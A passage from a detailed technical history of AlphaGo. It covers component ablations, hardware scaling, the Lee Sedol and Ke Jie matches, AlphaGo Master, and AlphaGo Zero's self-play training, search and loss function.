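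Rémi Coulom wrote on the day of the announcement that the value network was the most original idea in the paper and seemed extremely efficient. In DeepMind's tournament, however, removing it weakened the program less than removing either of the other two parts.

### The same test against unrelated programs

The ratings combine games against older programs with games among AlphaGo's own versions, and a small advantage may be easier to exploit against a near copy. The handicap games allow a separate check because Crazy Stone and Zen, given four stones, won some games against every version in the table below. The table compares the loss in rating with the loss calculated from win rates against these two programs alone.

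| Part removed | Loss in tournament rating | Loss against Crazy Stone with four stones | Loss against Zen with four stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 813 | 511 | 631 |
| Rollouts | 713 | 556 | 506 |
| Value network | 474 | 189 | 192 |

AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when it gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap, and 53% without the value network. These win rates correspond to leads of 210 and 21 Elo points, so the value network added 189 points, about 60% less than the 474 it added in the overall ratings. Every other part also added less against opponents such as Crazy Stone than in the overall ratings, but the value network's contribution fell the most. The margins of error on its two figures are roughly 100 and 130 points, too small to explain the difference.

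Handicap games may have put the value network at a disadvantage. DeepMind had trained it on games that began from an empty board, which rarely produce positions where Black has three extra moves. Its estimates were probably less accurate in those positions, so it may be worth between 190 and 474 points in even games against an unrelated opponent.

The more rating points DeepMind's newest idea, the value network, added to the cluster, the more it contributed to the result against Fan Hui. On this scale, Fan was rated 2,908 and the cluster 3,140. If removing the value network had lowered the cluster's rating by 474 points, the cluster would have won only about 20% of its games against him. With a drop of 190 points, it would have won about 56%.

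Elo ratings also assume that strength is transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C by a larger margin. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, calls this assumption the system's central limitation. Results for some versions of AlphaGo violated it. The version with rollouts alone won 78% of its games against Pachi, and the policy network without search won 78% against the version with rollouts alone. These two results imply that the policy network should have beaten Pachi about 93% of the time, but it won only 55%. The rating of 1,457 from which the order calculation starts is therefore less certain than it looks.

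At least one published result is probably an error. The policy network without search won 8% of its games against Crazy Stone but is listed as winning 100% against Zen, a program of almost the same strength. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, DeepMind played about nine games against Zen.

### What the search added

Without search, the policy network was rated 1,517, about level with Pachi, which ran 400,000 simulations a move. The complete program was rated 1,373 points higher. Differences of this size also occur in chess, where *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating of 3,251 for a network with search and 1,658 without it.

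The 1,373 points can't all be credited to the search, since it needs some way to judge the positions it reaches. With the policy network and the value network it reached 2,177, and with the policy network and rollouts it reached 2,416. DeepMind measured the effect of searching more cleanly by keeping all the parts and varying only the number of search threads, which run simulations in parallel in the same tree. With eight GPUs throughout, AlphaGo was rated 2,203 with one thread and 2,890 with 40. Each doubling from one thread to 32 added between 89 and 190 points, with the larger gains mostly coming from the first doublings.

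### What the hardware added

DeepMind tested these versions at two seconds a move.

| Machine | Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 48 | 8 | 2,203 |
| Single | 8 | 48 | 8 | 2,665 |
| Single | 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| Single | 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| Single | 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| Single | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Cluster | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Cluster | 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
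| Cluster | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Cluster | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The second GPU added 557 points, the next two added 112, and the four after those added 40. The second probably helped so much because positions had been queueing for the first. Forty threads could play up to about 40,000 rollouts a second. At the usual threshold of 40 simulations, up to 1,000 new positions a second would need the policy network, but one GPU could process only about 200 and also had to run the value network. AlphaGo therefore had to raise the threshold, which left it with a shallower tree and fewer useful estimates.

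The win rates are consistent with this. One thread with eight GPUs won 62% of its games against forty threads with one GPU, though the margin of error includes 50%. Fewer threads might have made better use of a single GPU, but DeepMind published no test of this.

Moving from one machine to the cluster used in the match multiplied the GPUs by 22 and the CPUs by 25, and added 250 rating points, or about 56 for each doubling of the GPUs. The first cluster in the table had eight times as many GPUs as the single machine but won only 52% of its games against it. That cluster had only 12 search threads, and its main machine had to send positions to other machines and wait for the answers. Beyond 112 GPUs, the gains were too small to measure reliably with the number of games played. The 176-GPU cluster was rated higher than the 112-GPU cluster but won only 36% of their games.

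Programs of this kind can keep benefiting from more search, despite these small gains. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open reimplementation of AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, reports that doubling the number of simulations still added about 200 points to the final version. Doubling AlphaGo's GPUs did not double its simulations, because the extra chips helped only as far as the threads and the network connections could keep them busy.

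Going by their ratings, AlphaGo would have won about 47% of its games against Fan Hui on one machine and 79% on the cluster. Its chance of winning a five-game match would have risen from roughly even to about 94%. These figures are rough because Fan's rating is uncertain.

### One GPU against 32 processors

Hiroshi Yamashita noticed on the day of the announcement that the cluster version of AlphaGo was about 1,200 points stronger than Crazy Stone. The exact lead was 1,211 points. AlphaGo with one GPU was already 252 points ahead, so measured from there, further hardware added the other 959 points, or 79% of the lead. Measured from two GPUs, further hardware added 33%. Without either network, the single-machine version would have been weaker than Crazy Stone, so by that comparison the networks account for its entire lead.

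The three calculations differ because the networks and the GPUs were useful only together. Crazy Stone and Zen had no way to use a GPU, and AlphaGo's networks were too slow without one. Any percentage split of the improvement between algorithms and hardware would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of starting point.

The one-GPU version still provides some evidence that AlphaGo's lead did not depend on a huge machine. With a rating of 2,181, it would be expected to win 81% of its games against Crazy Stone, even though it had two seconds per move while Crazy Stone had five, and queueing probably held it back.

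But the one-GPU version and Crazy Stone never played each other, and their ratings come from different tables. Only the versions with eight and 176 GPUs appear in both tables. Their ratings are 2,890 and 3,140 in each, with the same 77% score between them, although one table specifies five seconds a move and the other specifies two seconds. DeepMind may have used the same games in both tables, in which case one of the time limits is wrong. Or it may have carried the ratings over, which would make the two-second versions look too strong. Going from two to five seconds is 1.3 doublings of thinking time. At 50 to 100 points per doubling, the correction would lower the one-GPU version's rating by about 65 to 130 points, still leaving it ahead of Crazy Stone.

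The comparison was between unequal computers. AlphaGo had 48 CPUs as well as its GPU, and a GPU performs far more arithmetic per second than a CPU core. The results therefore support only the claim that AlphaGo could beat the best older programs on a single machine that an individual could plausibly have assembled.

### Training compute stayed fixed

That machine would have needed networks that DeepMind had trained on 50 GPUs for weeks. All the hardware tests used the same finished networks, so they measured only how much additional computation helped during a game. In March 2016, Demis Hassabis told Byford in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future* that AlphaGo didn't use much hardware in play, but that DeepMind needed a lot to train it and to run tournaments between its versions. Baudiš had likewise said in January that the approach needed a lot of computation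 for training but not for play.

To measure the value of training compute, DeepMind would have had to train AlphaGo several times with different amounts of it and rate each result. Jones later did this for Hex, a simpler board game, by training about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks learned only from self-play and used a tree search, as AlphaGo's successors did. Until they approached perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. Jones also varied the search on the largest board from one position to 512 and found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much computation during play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training compute in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

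If Jones's exchange rate applied to AlphaGo, about 14 times as much training would have replaced the 22-fold increase in GPUs between the single machine and the match cluster. The rate may well be different in Go, and AlphaGo's networks had learned partly from human games, so extra training could have gone into any of several stages, with different effects. DeepMind soon needed far less hardware during play. A comparison by DeepMind (2017) lists 176 GPUs for the version that beat Fan Hui and four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, for the much stronger versions of 2017. Training, better chips and changes to the algorithm all contributed to this reduction.

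## From Lee Sedol to Ke Jie, March 2016 to May 2017

Lee Sedol based his low opinion of AlphaGo on games it had played five months before their match. DeepMind had since built a much stronger version, which it later named AlphaGo Lee. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list the main changes in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The networks had 256 filters per layer instead of 192, and DeepMind trained them for longer. During play they ran on 48 TPUs instead of 176 GPUs, which let the search evaluate positions faster.

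AlphaGo Lee's value network also learned from better games. DeepMind had trained the October version's value network on games that the reinforced policy network played against itself without search, so it predicted results between players who missed much of what AlphaGo's search would find. For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind trained the value network on the results of fast games that the complete program played against itself. A better value network made the program stronger, and the stronger program produced better games for training the next value network. DeepMind repeated this cycle several times.

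Nobody outside DeepMind knew how much the program had improved. Lee recalled in *8 years later* (2024) that he had first thought the invitation was for a casual experiment and an easy victory. Before the match he expected to win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1, according to NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016).

### The match in Seoul

Lee and AlphaGo played five games without a handicap between 9 and 15 March 2016, all of which ended in resignation. Each side had two hours a game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods, both twice as long as in Fan Hui's formal games. The winner of the match would receive a million dollars, but the two sides had agreed to play all five games whatever the score.

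| Date | AlphaGo's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | White | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 10 March | Black | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 12 March | White | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 13 March | Black | Lee Sedol | 180 |
| 15 March | White | AlphaGo | 280 |

In the first game, Lee tried an unusual opening move to test the program. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) described the two sides as neck and neck throughout. But the commentator David Ormerod thought AlphaGo was ahead early, and modern analysis supports his view, according to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*. Lee resigned with almost half an hour left on his clock.

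The second game is famous for AlphaGo's move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. Players rarely make this move as high as the fifth line, because it lets the opponent take a large area along the side. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, a figure that presumably came from a policy network trained on human games.

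The search could still find a move with such a low probability quickly. Suppose the network assigns 50% to its top move, and that move's average value is zero. Under the October version's selection rule, the search would first try a 1-in-10,000 move after about 5,000 simulations. If the top move's average value were 0.1, it would take about 50,000. AlphaGo Lee examined about 100,000 moves a second, so the search would have taken half a second or less in either case.

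AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analysed the game with KataGo, a later and stronger open-source program, which would also have played move 37, but only after making one exchange. It is less clear whether the move won the game. Google DeepMind calls it pivotal, but the professional An Younggil thought that Lee answered it very well and that the lead changed hands several times afterwards. The American Go E-Journal reported Demis Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about halfway, when the commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead. Lee said he had never felt he was leading.

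Some of AlphaGo's later moves in that game looked like mistakes because they gave up points. The program chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. In Wikipedia's example, it would choose a move with a 99% chance of winning by 1.5 points over one with an 80% chance of winning by 20.

In the third game, Lee attacked from early on and later started a complicated ko fight, in which the two sides take turns recapturing a single stone. Neither of the first two games had tested AlphaGo in a ko. AlphaGo won the game and the match. An and Ormerod concluded that it was stronger than any known human player.

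### Move 78 and the collapse after it

The fourth game began with the same 11 moves as the second. Lee took territory along the edges and in the corners, let AlphaGo build a large framework in the centre and at the top, and then invaded it. Commentators had begun to think he was losing when he played move 78, a wedge between black stones in the centre. AlphaGo answered badly while still estimating its chance of winning at 70%. At move 87 the estimate suddenly fell, and most of its moves from then until move 101 were very poor. It resigned once its estimate dropped below 20%.

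Google gave move 78 the same 1-in-10,000 chance as move 37. Many professionals admired it, and Gu Li, a former world champion, called it a "divine move". But it probably should not have worked. Within days, some players on the forum Life in 19x19 argued in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* that Black had a good reply at L10. In *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero* (2018), hydrogenpi7 had the open-source program Leela Zero play both sides from the position after move 78, and Black still won. KataGo would also have kept a comfortable lead, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020).

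AlphaGo's estimate of 70% was therefore reasonable for a player who would find the right reply, but AlphaGo did not find it. Aja Huang of DeepMind said in a June 2016 talk that the answer may have been too deep in the search tree, or that the value network may have been trained on too few similar positions. He said the latest version answered the move correctly. Both wineandgolover, in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, and yoyoma discussed the talk. As far as yoyoma could tell from it, DeepMind had mostly just trained the program further.

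The bad moves after move 87 were a separate problem, which Ormerod considered typical of Monte Carlo programs. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning gains nothing by keeping the score close once that chance is low. If every sound move loses, it may give its highest rating to a crude threat that works only if the opponent overlooks the obvious answer. A human professional who falls behind usually plays solid moves and waits for a mistake.

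Lee said he would not exchange this one win for anything in the world. AlphaGo seemed to prefer White, and Lee had just won as White himself, so he asked to play the last game as Black. Fan explains in *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's official commentary, that the game still mattered because a second win would have suggested that Lee had found a reliable way to beat the program.

For a while he seemed to have done so. AlphaGo let a group die on the left side at move 58, and Hassabis said during the match that it had made a bad mistake. Michael Redmond, the American 9-dan commentator, suspected that it had missed a standard capturing technique that human players learn. According to Fan, however, AlphaGo's estimate of its chances hardly changed when the group died. The estimate was 56% after move 26, above 70% after move 68 and 92% after move 144. Commentators called the game close almost to the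 end. AlphaGo had lost the fourth game despite a high estimate, but this time it held on to its lead.

### AlphaGo Master

From late December 2016 to early January 2017, an unidentified player using the accounts Magister and Master won 60 games in a row on Asian Go servers. Fortune (2017) reported that the player was a new version of AlphaGo and had beaten professionals including Ke Jie. The games were unofficial and fast, mostly with 20 or 30 seconds a move. DeepMind later called this version AlphaGo Master.

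Master differed from AlphaGo Lee mainly in how its policy network learned. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Lee's value network on games played by the full program. For Master, it trained the policy network on such games too, teaching it to predict the moves the search chose. A search usually finds better moves than its policy network suggests. Once the network has learned those moves, the next search starts from better suggestions and finds even better moves. DeepMind repeated this process many times. In October 2017, DeepMind published the method with AlphaGo Zero, which used it without any human games.

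Accounts differ on whether Master learned from human games. In a May 2017 report on a talk by David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, Andy Okun wrote that DeepMind had trained Master entirely on games its predecessors played against themselves. Silver and colleagues wrote in their 2017 paper that training began with human games, and that Master kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-designed board features and rollouts. The accounts could both be true if the networks first learned to imitate people and then trained only on self-play.

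Master also needed far less hardware than AlphaGo Lee. Silver said it used a tenth of the computation and ran on a single machine. Okun reported that the machine had one TPU, but the paper lists four. Four is more likely because it is a twelfth of AlphaGo Lee's 48, which is close to Silver's tenth. In *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, pookpooi passed on a summary of the talk, according to which training took weeks instead of months.

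### Ke Jie in Wuzhen

DeepMind arranged a formal match with Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, from 23 to 27 May 2017. Each side had three hours a game. The night before the first game, Ke wrote that these would be his last three games against AI, as Synced (2017) reported.

Early in the first game, Ke played at the 3-3 point, deep in the corner, which human players seldom did but AlphaGo often did. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, remarked that Ke was playing AlphaGo at its own game. Ke lost by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but this is weak evidence of a close game because AlphaGo would give up points to make a win safer. Ke said afterwards that the program's judgement was "beyond our ability".

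Hassabis wrote that Ke pushed AlphaGo "right to the limit" in the second game (quoted in 9to5Google, 2017). Ke lost that game and the third by resignation. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition.

### Handicaps between versions

DeepMind also measured its programs by the handicaps they could give one another. Silver presented the results in Wuzhen:

| Stronger program | Weaker program | Handicap |
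|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Zen and Crazy Stone | 4 stones |
| AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Fan | 3 stones |
| AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Lee | 3 stones |

Added together, these handicaps put Master ten stones above Zen and Crazy Stone, which were about four stones weaker than a top professional, so Master would be six stones stronger than the best human players. But the stones in the table are not all worth the same, because DeepMind kept komi in the first comparison and, according to pookpooi, Silver said that the newer tests had none. By the usual convention, a three-stone handicap without komi offsets a gap of 2.5 ranks. AlphaGo Fan was about four ranks above Crazy Stone, so this correction puts Master nine ranks above the older programs and five above the top professionals.

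Even five is probably too many. DeepMind's researchers warned that handicaps between programs do not necessarily carry over to people. Professionals at the event suggested that this was because AlphaGo plays safe when ahead. A version that receives three stones starts with a large lead and gives most of it up by playing safe, so the stronger version gets chances to catch up that a careful human would not allow. The versions were also closely related, and the first AlphaGo's advantages had already looked larger against its own variants than against Crazy Stone and Zen.

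Later handicap games against people support the warning. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in *Go lives* (2026) that the Chinese program FineArt gives professionals two stones in casual games and wins about 90% of them. Two stones without komi offset a gap of 1.5 ranks. A 90% win rate adds 382 Elo points, or about 1.3 ranks at Labelle's 302 points per professional rank. FineArt would therefore be nearly three ranks stronger than these professionals, and it is probably stronger than Master was.

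Two stones have also been enough for the best players to win serious games. *Human vs AI handicap go* (Smith, 2019) describes Lee's win over the Korean program HanDol in December 2019, with one extra move at the start. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with two stones, although the organisers had turned down some of the settings that help KataGo in handicap games. These games could understate Master's lead in 2017, because professionals now train with such programs and may well be stronger than they were then. Even so, the games make a lead of five or six stones hard to believe.

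### When superhuman strength was established

AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016 in even games under normal match conditions, but the win did not show that the program could beat the best players reliably. A program only as strong as Lee would win at least four games out of five 19% of the time. Lee was also not clearly the best player in the world; some rankings placed him fourth, according to Wikipedia, and Ke Jie was first. AlphaGo's one loss came from a weakness that DeepMind had not known about, so nobody could tell how many others there were. The day before the fourth game, An and Ormerod had declared AlphaGo stronger than any human. Physics Today's *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) was more cautious after Lee had won that game, and the results support its claim that AlphaGo had not completely outstripped people.

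Master's 60 straight online wins are very unlikely to be luck. A player with a 95% chance in each game would win 60 in a row only about 5% of the time, so Master's true win rate against these professionals was very probably above 95%, which corresponds to a lead of more than 500 Elo points. The conditions weaken this evidence, because people make more mistakes when they have seconds to move, and the professionals had no title or prize at stake. But slower games would make the contest even only if the extra time helped the professionals by 500 Elo points more than it helped Master.

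The match against Ke tested whether Master's online dominance would carry over to long games. A program equal to Ke would win all three games 12.5% of the time, while one that wins 95% of its games would do so 86% of the time. AlphaGo's 3–0 win was therefore about seven times as likely if that dominance carried over as it would be if the two were equal. This assumes that the program DeepMind brought to Wuzhen was at least as strong as the January version.

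May 2017 is therefore the best date for when match results established superhuman play. Master was very probably superhuman by the time it appeared online at the end of 2016. AlphaGo Lee may also have been superhuman in March 2016, but five games against one opponent were too few to establish it.

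## AlphaGo Zero learns without human games, October 2017

On 18 October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used Master's training method but began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. It also did not use the hand-designed board features or rollouts that Master had kept.

### One network and a simpler search

Zero replaces the separate policy and value networks with a single one. For a position s, a network with weights θ gives

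(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move.

The network's input has 17 planes, compared with 48 in the October 2015 version. Eight planes mark the player's own stones in the current position and the seven before it, eight do the same for the opponent's stones, and the last gives the colour to move. The network needs the earlier positions because of the ko rule, and it needs the colour because White receives komi. The input includes no information about liberties, captures or ladders.

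Most of the network consists of residual blocks, a design from image recognition. Each block passes its input x through two convolutional layers to compute F(x), then outputs x + F(x). The block only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Zero's smaller network had 39 convolutional layers in its main body and the larger one had 79, compared with 12 in AlphaGo Lee's networks. Two short branches at the end produce p and v.

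Zero's search selects moves by nearly the same rule as the first AlphaGo's. When a simulation reaches a new position, the search adds it to the tree immediately, and the network evaluates it once. The search scores the position using only the network's value estimate, v, without playing a rollout.

### The training loop

Silver and colleagues started with random weights and ran these steps in parallel:

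1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. This takes about 0.4 seconds a move.
2. For every position, the program stores the search's move probabilities π and, once the game is over, the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. Training draws random batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
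4. After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the job of playing the training games.

The search probabilities come from the number of simulations N that tried each move:

π_a = N_a^(1/τ) / Σ_b N_b^(1/τ).

The temperature τ controls how varied the play is. For the first 30 moves of a game τ is 1, so a move that received 800 of the 1,600 simulations has a 50% chance of being played. After that τ is close to zero, and the program plays the move with the most simulations.

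As with Master, the network improves because the search's move probabilities, π, are usually better than the network's own, p. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move leads to good positions and uses 60% of its simulations on it. Training then raises the network's probability for that move towards 60%.

The network starts with random weights, so its first suggestions are useless. But even random games have winners, and training on their results teaches the network which positions near the end of a game are won. The search can then steer towards such positions, and the results of those better games teach the network to judge earlier positions.

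The two training targets provide different amounts of information. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out, the search probabilities are available as soon as each search ends, but the result is available only when the game ends. Each position therefore has its own detailed target for p, while all the positions in a game share one result.

### Noise and the 55% test

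A program that learns from its own games may never discover a good move that its network considers hopeless. To prevent this, DeepMind mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search:

P = 0.75 · p + 0.25 · η.

The values of η add up to 1 and come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which usually puts most of the noise on a few moves. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.1% and the move's η is 0.2, its probability in the search rises to about 5%. The search then tries the move but can still reject it if the results are poor.

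The 55% test was meant to keep a new network from replacing the old one by luck. A new network as good as the old one would win more than 220 of 400 games about 2% of the time, and one with a long-run win rate of 48% would pass only about once in 500 attempts. The test also delayed some real improvements. A network with a long-run win rate of 52% had only about a one-in-ten chance of passing, although training continued and a later version could try again.

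To save time, the program resigned games that it evaluated as clearly lost. If it resigned a game it could have won, it would learn from a false result. DeepMind therefore had it play 10% of games to the end, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resigned games would have been winnable.

### The loss

Training reduces a single number, called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

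The first term, (z − v)², is the squared error of the predicted result, as in the first AlphaGo's value network. If v is 0.2 and the player wins, the term is 0.8², or 0.64.

The second term, −πᵀ log p, measures how poorly the network's probabilities match the search's. It multiplies the logarithm of each move's p by that move's π, adds up the products and changes the sign. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, while the search gives them 10%, 70% and 20%. The term is then

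−(0.1 · log 0.5 + 0.7 · log 0.3 + 0.2 · log 0.2) = 1.23.

The cross-entropy would fall to its minimum, 0.80, if the network matched the search exactly. Training changes the scores that produce the three probabilities in proportion to π − p, the search's probability minus the network's, which here is −0.4, +0.4 and 0. When a network learns to imitate a human game, the target is 100% for the move played and zero for all others. The search's probabilities also give the network information about how good the alternatives are.

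The third term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights, multiplied by c = 0.0001. It penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual positions. The first two terms count equally.

### Why training was stable

AlphaGo Zero's only opponent in training was its current best version, yet David Silver and colleagues report that it improved smoothly. Programs that learn by playing themselves often learn to exploit a weakness in their current opponent, forget how to deal with older strategies and then lose to them. In 2015 DeepMind had guarded against this by having its reinforced network play randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Silver said after the announcement that the team's first attempts to learn entirely from self-play had been quite unstable.

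Silver credited the search. The 2015 method made every move of a won game more probable, including the bad ones. In Zero, the search examines the replies to each move before the network learns from it, so it can often refute a trick before the network comes to rely on it. Thomas Anthony, who had independently developed a very similar method for the board game Hex, gave the same explanation. His program still learned stably without the added noise, data from earlier rounds or rotated copies of positions, which makes those alternative explanations less likely.

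Some of these ideas were old. Policy iteration, which alternates between judging the current way of playing and improving it, dates from 1960. NeuroGo and another program, RLGO, had learned Go through self-play but played only at a weak amateur level. In 2014, Guo and colleagues had trained Atari-playing networks on the output of a tree search, but the search never used the networks, so it couldn't improve with them.

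DeepMind still gave Zero some knowledge of the game. Zero was programmed with the rules, and it scored its training games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply without judging which stones are dead. The structure of its network matched the board's grid, and DeepMind used the eight rotations and reflections of each position in both training and search. DeepMind also tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run on Go. But Zero was given no examples of good play or advice about it. It was allowed to fill in its own eyes, which all earlier programs had ruled out.

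### Three days of training

The first run lasted about three days and used the smaller network, which DeepMind describes as having 20 blocks. Zero played 4.9 million games, and DeepMind trained the network on 700,000 batches containing about 1.4 billion positions in total, or roughly 290 for each game.

After three hours of training, Zero concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had a basic grasp of territory, influence and which groups could live. It also found many joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals have worked out over centuries. At 47 hours the corner sequence it played most often was a common professional one that begins with an invasion at the 3-3 point, but it later favoured a variation that professionals had not known. Surprisingly, it learned to read ladders much later than other skills, although they are among the first things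 people learn. A ladder can run across the whole board, and Zero no longer had the input planes that showed the first AlphaGo whether a ladder would work.

After 36 hours of training, Zero's rating passed AlphaGo Lee's in games played at 0.4 seconds a move. After 72 hours, Zero played 100 games against the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same time limits as in Seoul, and won all of them. A program with a 600-point Elo lead would win about 97% of its games, and would win 100 in a row less than 5% of the time, so Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee was very probably more than 600 points.

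The hardware used during play cannot explain this gap. Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 spread over many machines. Zero's chips were not a newer kind either. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* describes them as first-generation TPUs, each about as fast at running a network as one Titan V, a graphics card on general sale. DeepMind's advantage in computing power was in training, when Zero had to run 1,600 simulations for every move of every game.

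### Forty days of training

DeepMind then trained the larger network, which had 40 blocks, starting again from random weights. This run lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games, six times as many as the first run. DeepMind trained the network on 3.1 million batches and used the network from the first run to retune the search settings.

The finished program played 100 games against Master with two hours a side and won 89. DeepMind also rated all its main versions of AlphaGo in a tournament with five seconds a move.

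| Program | Chips during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Zero's network without search | Not given | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to connect the rating scale to human play, because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo would have been unrealistically high. The 327-point difference between Zero and Master implies that Zero should win about 87% of their games, close to the 89% it won in the long match. Zero never played an official match against a professional, so the evidence that it was superhuman comes from its results against AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master.

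Without any search, Zero's network was rated only 89 points below the full AlphaGo Fan system, which ran on a 176-GPU cluster. That difference implies the network would win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan by playing its most probable move each time. The first AlphaGo's policy network, rated on nearly the same scale, had reached only 1,517 without search. Search added 2,130 points to Zero's network, more than it had added in any earlier version, although part of that gain again comes from the value estimate.

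### How much the network design added

Zero differed from AlphaGo Lee in both its network and its training. To test the network design separately, DeepMind trained four designs on the same last two million games of an earlier Zero run. Two used residual blocks and two used AlphaGo Lee's 12 ordinary layers. Within each pair, one design predicted both moves and results with a single network, and the other used a separate network for each. All four then played with Zero's search at five seconds a move.

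Switching to residual networks, which were also more than three times as deep, added more than 600 Elo points, a gain that reflects both changes. Sharing one network added about 600 more. The shared network was slightly worse at predicting professional moves but better at predicting who would win. Silver and colleagues attribute its advantage partly to speed, but more to learning both tasks together, which pushes the network towards features useful for more than one purpose.

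A rough calculation supports this explanation. Two separate networks of the same size take about twice as much computation per position as one shared network, so sharing lets the program run about twice as many simulations. At ELF OpenGo's rate of about 200 points per doubling, speed would account for about a third of the 600 points and better judgement for the rest.

Together the two design changes added about 1,200 rating points, slightly more than the 1,119 points between AlphaGo Lee and Master, which already had the new design. This doesn't show that the network accounts for all of Master's improvement, because all four test networks learned from Zero's games, which were far better than anything available when DeepMind trained AlphaGo Lee. The test measured how much each design gained from good data, but not how the training loop produced that data. The ratings also come from games between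 closely related programs, and such games had exaggerated the value of components in the first AlphaGo.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the change of algorithm made the system so much more powerful and efficient. The most direct test of this would be to run the whole training loop with AlphaGo Lee's old networks, but DeepMind did not publish that experiment. Outside DeepMind, Tristan Cazenave was also applying the new design, residual networks, to Go at about the same time. He reached amateur dan level with a network that only predicted human moves.

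### How much human games were worth

DeepMind also trained a network with Zero's 20-block design on human games from KGS and used the same kind of search to play. This program was much stronger than Zero at first, but Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

The human-trained network correctly predicted 60.4% of moves in KGS games it had not seen, compared with 57.0% for the first AlphaGo's most accurate network. To keep it from memorising results, DeepMind gave the error in predicting the winner only a hundredth of its usual weight. The following table compares its predictions with Zero's on professional games that none of the networks had used in training.

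| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Zero after 3 days, 20 blocks | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Zero after 40 days, 40 blocks | 51.3% | 0.180 |

Although Zero had never seen a human game, it predicted the winners of professional games better than the network trained on human games. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at this, but their own figures show the opposite. Zero agreed less often with the professionals' moves, which the team took as a sign that it might be learning a qualitatively different strategy. The difference was limited, though, since Zero's first choice was still the professional's move about half the time. The stronger 40-block network also agreed with professionals more often than the 20-block one.

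In *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (Quanta Magazine, 2017), Satinder Singh, a University of Michigan computer scientist who was not involved in the work, argued against training on human data. He said a program that learns to imitate people can at best "learn to imitate humans" and will never find some new insights. This applies to the comparison network, which learned only by imitating people, but not to Master, which went on to learn from its own games and became far stronger than the people it first imitated.

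The clearest result of the AlphaGo Zero experiment is that human games were unnecessary. How much they helped or hurt a program that also learned from self-play remains uncertain. Zero's 89–11 win over Master does not settle whether they held Master back, because Master also had hand-designed features and rollouts, and DeepMind did not publish a version that differed from Zero only in starting from human games. Most of the rating gain after AlphaGo Lee came before DeepMind gave up human data. Master gained 1,119 points over AlphaGo Lee, and Zero added another 327.

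### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 5 December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero left out the parts of AlphaGo Zero that depended on Go. It did not use rotations and reflections of the board, because the rules of chess and shogi lack those symmetries, and it used the same search settings for all three games, apart from the amount of noise.

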